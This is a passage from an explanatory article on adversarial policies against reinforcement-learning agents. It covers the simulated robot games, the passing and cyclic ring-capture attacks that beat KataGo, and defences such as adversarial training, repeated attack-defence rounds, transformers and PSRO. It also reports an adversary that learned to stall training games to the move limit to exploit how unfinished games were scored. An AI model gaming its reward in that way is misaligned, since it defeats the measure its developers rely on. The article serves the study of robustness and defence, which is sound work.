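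The blindfold result also shows that extra information can hurt a learned policy. The runner won 14% of games when it could see the adversary and 99% when it couldn't. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, since it could ignore whatever didn't help.

### Stronger attacks

The basic attack maximises the adversary's return. This minimises the victim's return only if the game is zero-sum, and many games aren't, because designers penalise both players for a draw or award points during play. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, instead maximise the adversary's expected return minus the victim's. In the strategy game StarCraft II, which has many intermediate rewards, their adversary won 98% of games and the basic one won 31%. Unlike the basic attack, theirs requires the attacker to know the victim's reward at each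 step.

In Sumo Ants, their adversary exploited a rule that gives a draw to a player that falls out of the ring without having touched its opponent. The adversary jumped out and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Blindfolding the victim made almost no difference there, but in You Shall Not Pass it raised the victim's success against the new adversary from 26% to 98%. The blindfold test can therefore distinguish an adversary that exploits the victim's policy from one that exploits the rules.

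The StarCraft result is more mixed. A blindfolded victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the basic adversary but in only 24% against the stronger one. The stronger adversary was probably also better at StarCraft.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to imitate the victim, then used it to work out when an attack would matter most. Their training runs varied less than those of the basic attack, but the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass was only about 60%.

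Bui and colleagues train the imitator alongside the adversary. A network learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the victim's, and the imitator learns to produce actions that the network misclassifies as the victim's. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives that prediction as an extra observation. In the stronger version, the imitator also learns to make the adversary's task harder. The table gives the win rates they measured, each over 1,000 games, with the stronger version in the last column.

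| Game | Normal opponent | Basic attack | Maximising the difference in returns | Imitating the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

Imitation helped most in Sumo Humans, where the adversary has to stay standing while the victim charges at it. It did not help in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, both refined attacks mostly ended in draws.

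Bui and colleagues also blindfolded the opponents instead of the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but the basic adversary's fell only from 56% to 48%. The adversary seems to hardly react to the runner and to mostly perform a fixed routine that makes the runner fall.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, improved how the adversary explores. The basic adversary explores by adding random noise to its movements, so it tends to stay close to what it already does. Their adversary also earns a bonus for bringing the two robots into situations that its earlier versions rarely reached. The bonus starts at full weight, which is reduced when an update lowers the adversary's win rate. With this method, the adversary's win rate rose from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass,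 and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend.

But the new adversary in You Shall Not Pass stays on its feet and intercepts the runner. Its 84% is a better lower bound on exploitability than 60%, however the adversary achieves it. It is weaker evidence that the runner has absurd weaknesses, though, because a competent blocker ought to beat a mediocre runner.

In these later experiments, the basic attack won less often in You Shall Not Pass than the 86% that Gleave and colleagues originally reported. It won about half the games for Guo and colleagues, 56% for Bui and colleagues and just under 60% for Zheng and colleagues. Gleave and colleagues had reported the best of five training runs, which probably explains part of the gap. A tester looking for weaknesses should keep the best run, but the lower figures are a better guide to how well a typical attempt works.

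An adversary that can observe the victim's internal activations learns much faster. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained adversaries against 20 victims in a simulated football game. Those that could observe the victim's activations at every step did as well after 5 million steps as the ordinary attack did after 50 million. Casper and colleagues argue that this favours the defence, because developers can usually inspect their own agent's internals and outsiders usually can't.

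All these attacks need a new training run for each victim. In *L2E*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) instead train a single policy to adapt to unfamiliar opponents after a few interactions, though they tested it only on two poker games and a simple grid version of football.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, weaken the attacker instead. They point out that the original adversaries behave so oddly that a still picture gives them away, and that a real attacker may have only partial control of the other agent. In their model, the adversarial policy chooses the agent's action with probability ε at each step, and the agent's normal policy chooses it otherwise. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the attack can change the victim's expected return by at most

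2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε. No return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1. Their experiments are more informative. In a simulated sumo game, the restricted adversaries won as often as unrestricted ones while looking much more normal.

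### Were the victims too weak?

Gleave and colleagues described their victims as state of the art, but Gleave conceded to Filan that the simulated kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". The kickers are far from expert, since they fail against a motionless goalkeeper in a third or more of games. A humanoid that can barely keep its balance may have many weaknesses of this kind, and we learn little about a policy that plays better than any person by finding one of them.

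The setup also favors the attacker, which practices for millions of steps against a victim that learns nothing. Gleave expressed some sympathy for the victim, saying that if someone could erase his memory after every chess game and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him do something incredibly stupid every time.

However, the victims had passed the OpenAI team's tests, which were standard for the field, and one had coped well with random pushes. Even if the robots were mediocre, it is troubling that these tests missed a fault that a desktop computer could find in under a day.

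Experiments on these robots can't show whether greater skill removes such faults. In 2020, Gleave guessed that a state-of-the-art neural network would still be vulnerable on its own, but that adding tree search would make the attack much harder, because the adversary would have to fool a victim that could look ahead and see the consequences of a stupid move. Testing that guess required a victim that plays better than people do, which researchers later found in Go.

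## Attacking a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was a demanding test of Gleave's guess about tree search because it searches ahead before every move and normally beats the best human players. Professionals and enthusiasts had also practised with it since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses that the attacks exposed.

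### The rules of Go

In Go, one player has black stones and the other has white, and they take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

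A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores their own stones plus the empty points that only their stones surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players usually agree on which stones cannot escape capture and remove them. The computer rules in these experiments remove these stones only where the surrounding stones are provably safe.

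### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo can play without search, choosing moves from the policy head alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is about as good as a weak professional when it plays this way.

Normally KataGo also runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations, and each visit adds one position. To decide where to add it, the search starts from the current position and walks down the tree. Whenever it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

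V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the value head's estimates for the positions already searched after move c, p(c) is the policy head's probability for c, n(c) is the number of those positions, N is the sum of n(c) over all moves, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the moves that look best for the opponent.

Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. One move has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.6 and 90 visits, so it scores 0.60 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.67. Another has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 10 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.86. The search visits the second move next because that move has had so few visits. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the average value matters more. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

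Through self-play, the network's policy head learns to imitate the result of the search, and its value head learns to predict who will win. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip. They estimate that it becomes stronger than the best human players at about 128 visits per move.

### Training the adversary

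As in the robot experiments, the victim stays frozen and the adversary can only make legal moves. But here the adversary has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but can't read the weights. The adversary is a network with a tree search, trained in much the same way as KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, since learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim.

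Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's tree search to draw the victim's replies from the victim's own policy head. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies because the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did this against KataGo would plan for an opponent that plays like the adversary.

This predicts the moves of a victim that doesn't search very accurately, but it underestimates a victim that does. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. If the adversary used 600 visits and the victim 4,096, each of the adversary's moves would require about 2.5 million evaluations. The team used the faster version for training.

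The adversary's network started with random weights and needed only about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. At first it lost almost every game, and Timbers and colleagues suspect their chess attacker learned nothing in the same situation. Wang and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They also trained the network to predict details such as who would own each point at the end of the game, so it could learn from games it lost. And they used a curriculum that started with early versions published by KataGo's developers and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

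### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 V100 days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary claims one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest, where KataGo has far more territory. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, and its scattered stones stop KataGo from scoring much of the area around them.

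Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and KataGo had trained under these computer rules as well as others, with the current rules given to the network as an input. This is evidence against the suspicion that KataGo was just playing by human conventions, under which a player might well pass in such a position and expect the scattered stones to come off. The value head was also badly wrong, giving KataGo more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move in a sample of 250 games, of which it won 1.2%. The adversary's value head predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions.

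This weakness was fairly shallow. Even a simple script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of games when KataGo played Black without search. A little search largely protected KataGo from the trained adversary, which won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits. Simulating KataGo's search raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but it still won only 8% of games at 16 visits.

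The team then wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength, but it created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so both players should pass. The patched program had to move anyway, and another adversary learned to set up such positions.

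### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched program. Once the adversary could beat the newest network without search, the curriculum raised the victim's visits in steps from 2 to 131,072. Training took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, although the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training. The victim's own search in the later stages used much of this compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

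The finished adversary also beat KataGo without the patch, so it wasn't relying on a fault the patch introduced. It used 600 visits per move in these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and a beginner-level opponent should never win at that setting.

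In one typical game, the adversary plays so badly that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds this loop from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could save the loop with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere instead, and loses the whole loop and the game.

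More search is a limited defense because it uses the same value head to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the value head rates a doomed ring as safe, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move with 1,600 visits. In eight of them, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But the adversary adapted when it trained against more search. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, up from 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions that it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

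Gleave's guess was therefore partly right. Search stopped the passing attack and made the cyclic attack require more compute, but no practical amount of search made KataGo safe.

Timbers and colleagues had used a similar method on a replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that also learned Go through self-play. Their attacker won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The victim's strength is uncertain because the replica is private and has never played a person. Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing the replica with human players through chains of other programs. Depending on the chain, the estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. The KataGo result is better evidence about superhuman programs because the KataGo victims were much stronger than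 any person in ordinary play.

### Beginners, other programs and a human attacker

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. The team also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. In these games the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, which may have weakened its play slightly.

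The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, forming a loop like the one among the simulated robots. The adversary's losses to amateurs also show that the team had not just found a more efficient way to train a strong Go player.

At one stage of training, the adversary even did worse against a very early KataGo network than against the finished one. Wang and colleagues think the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its stones.

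The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of 132 games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

People were better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, which ran KataGo and had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, meaning it started with nine extra stones on the board. With that advantage, a professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000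 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

Pelrine's wins matter more for security than the adversary's small successes against other programs. They show that an attacker can develop a strategy on an open program, learn the idea behind it, and use it on a program whose network they can't query.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

In games that KataGo loses to the adversary, its value head puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. This estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

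Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring was responsible by making pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring without changing the best moves or the winner, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The team then compared the network's activations on the two positions. Each layer computes 256 maps of the board, called channels, and at layer 26 the activations differed mainly in a few of them. The same channels differed in a later network that KataGo's developers had retrained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken, a similar small change had no such effect on those channels.

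This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, though it comes from only a few positions. It doesn't show where the mistake begins, since layer 26 may just pass on an error from earlier layers.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested in an online discussion of the attack that the network overcounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of ten stones has three liberties. After ten steps the count is three, but after twenty it is six. The network would then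 treat a group on the verge of capture as safe.

Wu is more than 70% confident in the broad idea that the network's structure makes the correct method hard to learn and that rings are too rare in training to make the network learn it. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, so being surrounded isn't enough to cause it. He also found the same errors in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which all learned in a similar way to KataGo.

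Nobody has traced the double counting inside the network. Wang and colleagues note that a hand-written routine gives KataGo liberty counts as inputs, so Wu's account requires the network to make its own judgement despite having those counts. Wu did not know whether a transformer, a kind of network that can directly combine information from distant points, would avoid the problem, and researchers later trained one to find out.

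A member of Wang's team asked in the same discussion whether the weakness came from convolutional networks or from self-play. Another participant replied that it could be both, because a network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to the same attack in another, and forget the first defence while learning the second. Wu's explanation also depends on both the network's difficulty with rings and their rarity in training.

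### What the self-play guarantees leave out

The convergence proofs for idealised self-play seem to rule out this kind of failure. Under fictitious play, KataGo's opponent would eventually have found the cyclic attack or a better one, and KataGo would have had to learn a reply.

In practice, KataGo trained against copies of itself that could not build and capture a ring, so tens of millions of games did not correct the mistake. The network's limited size may also prevent it from representing an unexploitable strategy.

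An unlimited tree search is also guaranteed never to make a mistake, because it would evaluate every line of play to the end. But KataGo still got five positions wrong after a billion visits, so this guarantee means little for any search that could be run in practice.

Some also argue that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so self-play should have fewer problems at a high level. Wang and colleagues treat their result as evidence against relying on this. The argument could still be right about games between strong players, since the adversary is a weak player. But that would do little to reassure a designer, because an attacker doesn't have to be good at the game in general.

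### Is KataGo superhuman?

The forum post that prompted Wu's comments was originally titled "Go has been un-solved". Critics objected that a game is "solved" only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go. The author then changed the title to say that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet.

The author argued that the score of the match is what counts. Chess players prepare with computers and friends, and we still credit them with the win. Pelrine similarly had to understand the strategy and apply it to new positions on his own. One critic replied that the attack had required 7% to 14% of KataGo's training compute, and that someone who could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times might also find a way to beat him. The author doubted that a weak player could use a strategy found this way.

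Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman judged by its results against people who play ordinary Go, but not if a superhuman program must beat every person who has studied it. The ratings in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* measure only performance in ordinary play. They are based on ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four top professionals and a chain of matches between programs. This method assumes that strength is transitive, an assumption that the cyclic attack violates.

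### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He resigned the first after 245 moves, according to the South Korean newspaper report *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, taking the match 2–1.

According to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official game. This is more defensible than the claim in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* that Shin was the first human to defeat it, because Pelrine had done so by 2023.

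Shin did open the second game with the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence that has troubled Go programs in the past. Wang and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of such programs, but KataGo's developers had already added many of its variations to the training. A report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), gives a different reason for the choice. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points, and a long opening sequence fills part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

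Shin also played the third game cautiously. He avoided fights and protected his territory, attacking only from move 80, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Neither Chinese report mentions a captured ring, and the scores make one unlikely. On the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, seven of the adversary's eight sample wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits are by more than 100 points, because the captured ring is so large. Shin's narrow wins look much more like the result of keeping a head start than of capturing a ring, though only an expert study of the game records could rule out smaller exploits.

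The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, as 羊城晚报 reports, could not calculate during his turns. His win was still an achievement, because KataGo had previously dominated professionals who had the same two-stone handicap. It suggests that the best human player still needs a head start of around two stones in ordinary Go. With the cyclic attack, Pelrine could beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

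## Hardening the agent and attacking it again

Once testers have found an attack, the obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training the policy against that attack. This usually stops the attack, but the agent may be no better at resisting a new one. A proper test of a defence therefore has four steps: find an attack, train the victim on it, check that the victim still plays well against ordinary opponents, and then train a new attacker against the hardened victim, which is the step where many defences first fail.

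### Retraining the robots

Gleave and colleagues followed these steps with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the game in which an adversary wins by crumpling to the ground. They froze the adversary and resumed the runner's training. In one version, the runner trained only against the adversary. In another, it faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game.

Both versions cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%. But the runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. The runner that trained against both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against a normal blocker but that an adversary can easily manipulate. If so, it is hard to remove the weakness without losing some of the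 skill.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. But the first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues saw this as a reason to scale up the defence, since the runner no longer seemed so easily confused. The evidence is thin because it comes from one game and one round of retraining.

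### What would make a Go program robust

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried much harder to secure Go programs against the cyclic attack, in which an opponent captures a large ring of the program's stones. Go should be a favourable setting for this. The best programs are far stronger than people in ordinary play, and an opponent can only make legal moves. Playing well and playing robustly don't conflict in principle, since nobody can exploit an optimal player. The defenders also know which attack to prepare for, and even a beginner can understand the defence, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

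The team used three standards of robustness. Human robustness means that the program never makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would consistently avoid in the same position. Training-compute robustness is the least compute an attacker needs to train an adversary that wins at a chosen rate. Testers can only find an upper limit for this, because someone may always discover an attack that needs less compute. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results improve as it searches more.

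As a baseline for the last standard, Tseng and colleagues measured how much search a program needs to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. For every defended program they tested, the strongest adversary was harder to beat with extra search than this copy was, even though an adversary that plays like a beginner should be much easier to beat.

They tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. The table shows the results of attacks on each defended program. The last column gives the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim.

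| Victim | Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Hand-made positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Hand-made positions | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Hand-made positions | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
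| KataGo, May 2024 | More hand-made positions | Cyclic, large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More hand-made positions | Cyclic, large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth-round victim | Alternating rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round victim | Alternating rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Ninth-round victim | Alternating rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
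| Ninth-round victim | Alternating rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Ninth-round victim | Alternating rounds | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Ninth-round victim | Alternating rounds | Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | New kind of network | Original cyclic adversary | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | New kind of network | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

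### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022, after they learned of the cyclic attack. Ordinary self-play rarely produces a large ring, so they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions that already contained one. They added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. This let KataGo practise defending rings without first discovering how to attack them.

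The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But the team that had found the cyclic attack trained that adversary further, and it then won 47% of games against the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training, and their adversary won more often. It almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had blocked many variants of the attack and left only a narrow range that still worked.

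To find a different attack, the researchers returned to an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. They trained it against the December network, and it discovered the "gift" attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary has arranged the stones so that this exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the rule did not exist.

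Finding this attack also required changing the adversary's reward. At one stage, the adversary learned to drag out 59% of its training games to the move limit. The software scored unfinished games from the current board, so the team worried that the adversary would stall in positions that scored as wins but would be lost if both sides played on. The stalling stopped after they began counting these games as losses, and later as worse than losses.

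In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the win rate of the fixed-shape cyclic attack had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and that of the gift attack from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Testing only these two attacks would have missed a remaining weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which learned to build a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They stopped its training while it was still improving, because the victim's search now needed a lot of compute.

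These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024. Its developers began releasing larger networks that month, and the team did not attack them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting with an undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The team then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

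Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on. It could also beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from all previous rounds. But it rarely won 100% of games, which is odd for a professional-level program facing an opponent that plays terribly.

All nine adversaries used the cyclic attack, but they varied the location and size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who knew how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The victims had seen thousands of games decided by rings, yet what they learned from one version did not carry over smoothly to the next. This poor generalisation is a bigger problem than any single attack, because a defender can't list every possible ring.

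The ninth adversary had adapted to every earlier victim, which an outside attacker usually could not do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate victims. One started from the same early network as the gift attack but learned another cyclic attack. It leaves many of its stones in "atari", the Go term for being one move from capture, and then threatens to cut the victim's ring in two. The victim could capture some of these stones and escape, but it connects the ring by filling its own last liberty and loses the whole ring. The other passes for its first few moves, so the team named it the stalling adversary.

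Both attacks worked well at 512 visits but almost never worked at 4,096, so the nine rounds made the program safer when it searched a lot. Of the three adversaries, only the ninth still won often at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the project, describes the new attacks as harder to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo, which is true at 4,096 visits but not always with less search. The atari adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 V100 days, sooner than the original adversary did against the undefended program.

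The final victim was also weaker than the undefended network it had started from, which won 66% of the games between them when both used 4,096 visits. An ideal Go player could be both strong and robust, but with this procedure, partial robustness came with some loss of strength.

### Replacing the convolutional network

To test David Wu's suggestion that the convolutional network partly caused the mistake, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. The program learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program. They estimate that it matches the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

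The original adversary beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. After some retraining, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The compute figures in the table look large because the transformer had trained for only 563 V100 days and the retraining started from an adversary that had already used much more compute. The retraining itself took about 409 V100 days, less than the transformer's training.

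The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They trained their transformer with about a fortieth of the compute used to train the KataGo network in the original experiments.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They took 24 positions from games in which the cyclic adversary had beaten KataGo, and had each network play every position against the adversary 30 times, for 720 games. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of its games, while the mixed network lost 24%. The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go.

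Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, so their result is weak evidence of robustness. For example, KataGo's May 2024 network lost only 3% of games to an older cyclic adversary but 75% to a new one.

Their experiment does suggest, however, that self-play is not the whole explanation. Both of their Go networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still misjudged the rings. Large rings are rare in ordinary Go whoever is playing, which fits the part of Wu's account about a lack of examples.

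### What attack and defence cost

Blocking a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 V100 days to train the victims and 5,114 to train the adversaries, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim learned its defence in 8 V100 days, and the next adversary took 1,195 to get around it. The team thinks a badly chosen curriculum wasted about 420 of those days, so the ratio might be somewhat lower in a better-run experiment.

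This favours the defender less than it may seem, because a defender who uses this method must also supply the compute for the attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. Limited compute also meant that, from the fifth round to the eighth, the team could train adversaries only against victims that used 64 visits or fewer. Some of these adversaries were weak, which gave the later victims poor opponents to train against. Nine rounds with this much compute failed to secure the program, but a defender with much more might do better.

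Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to harden agents further. One is to train victims to generalise from fewer attacks, which existing training methods for Go do not achieve. The other is to find attacks with less computation, so that the victim can train on many more of them. For example, latent adversarial training perturbs the network's internal activations directly instead of searching for a real sequence of moves that has the same effect.

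*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, another approach that takes little compute. It searches for varied situations that a fixed policy handles badly, and it does not train an adversary. A defender could in principle add those situations to the policy's training, much as KataGo's developers added positions with rings.

A defender could also keep updating the victim while attackers train against it, so that they no longer face a fixed policy. This might work for a program that runs only on a company's servers. It would do little for KataGo, since anyone can download a copy and train an attack against that fixed version.

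### Training against populations

A more ambitious defence is to replace self-play with a method that searches for exploits throughout training. Gleave and colleagues proposed training agents against a growing and varied population of opponents, with long periods against a fixed opponent so that they don't get stuck in a local equilibrium. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave tried a population defence in two simple environments and found that attackers needed more training to exploit the victim.

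Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more systematic version of this idea. It keeps a list of policies, plays them all against one another, and uses the results to calculate an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players can choose only from the list. It then trains a new policy to score as high as possible against that equilibrium, adds it to the list, and repeats the process.

Suppose the list for rock-paper-scissors contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which joins the list. With only rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the best response is now "always scissors". With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response does better than break even against this mixture, so the procedure stops. Self-play against only the latest policy would have gone from scissors back to rock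 and kept cycling.

Finding a best response is trivial in this example, but in Go it means training an adversary. The nine adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' experiment took an average of 568 V100 days each. At that rate, 100 best responses would take about 57,000 V100 days, more than the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's entire training had taken by May 2024. PSRO would also stop too early if its learner missed an exploit.

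### Training towards an equilibrium

Other methods aim for an equilibrium without keeping a list of opponents. For each decision in a game, counterfactual regret minimisation records how much better each alternative action would have done (its regret), then shifts towards the actions with the most accumulated regret. A program that used it beat professional poker players.

DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, uses a method that works with neural networks in much larger games. It adjusts each player's reward with a term like

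−η · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

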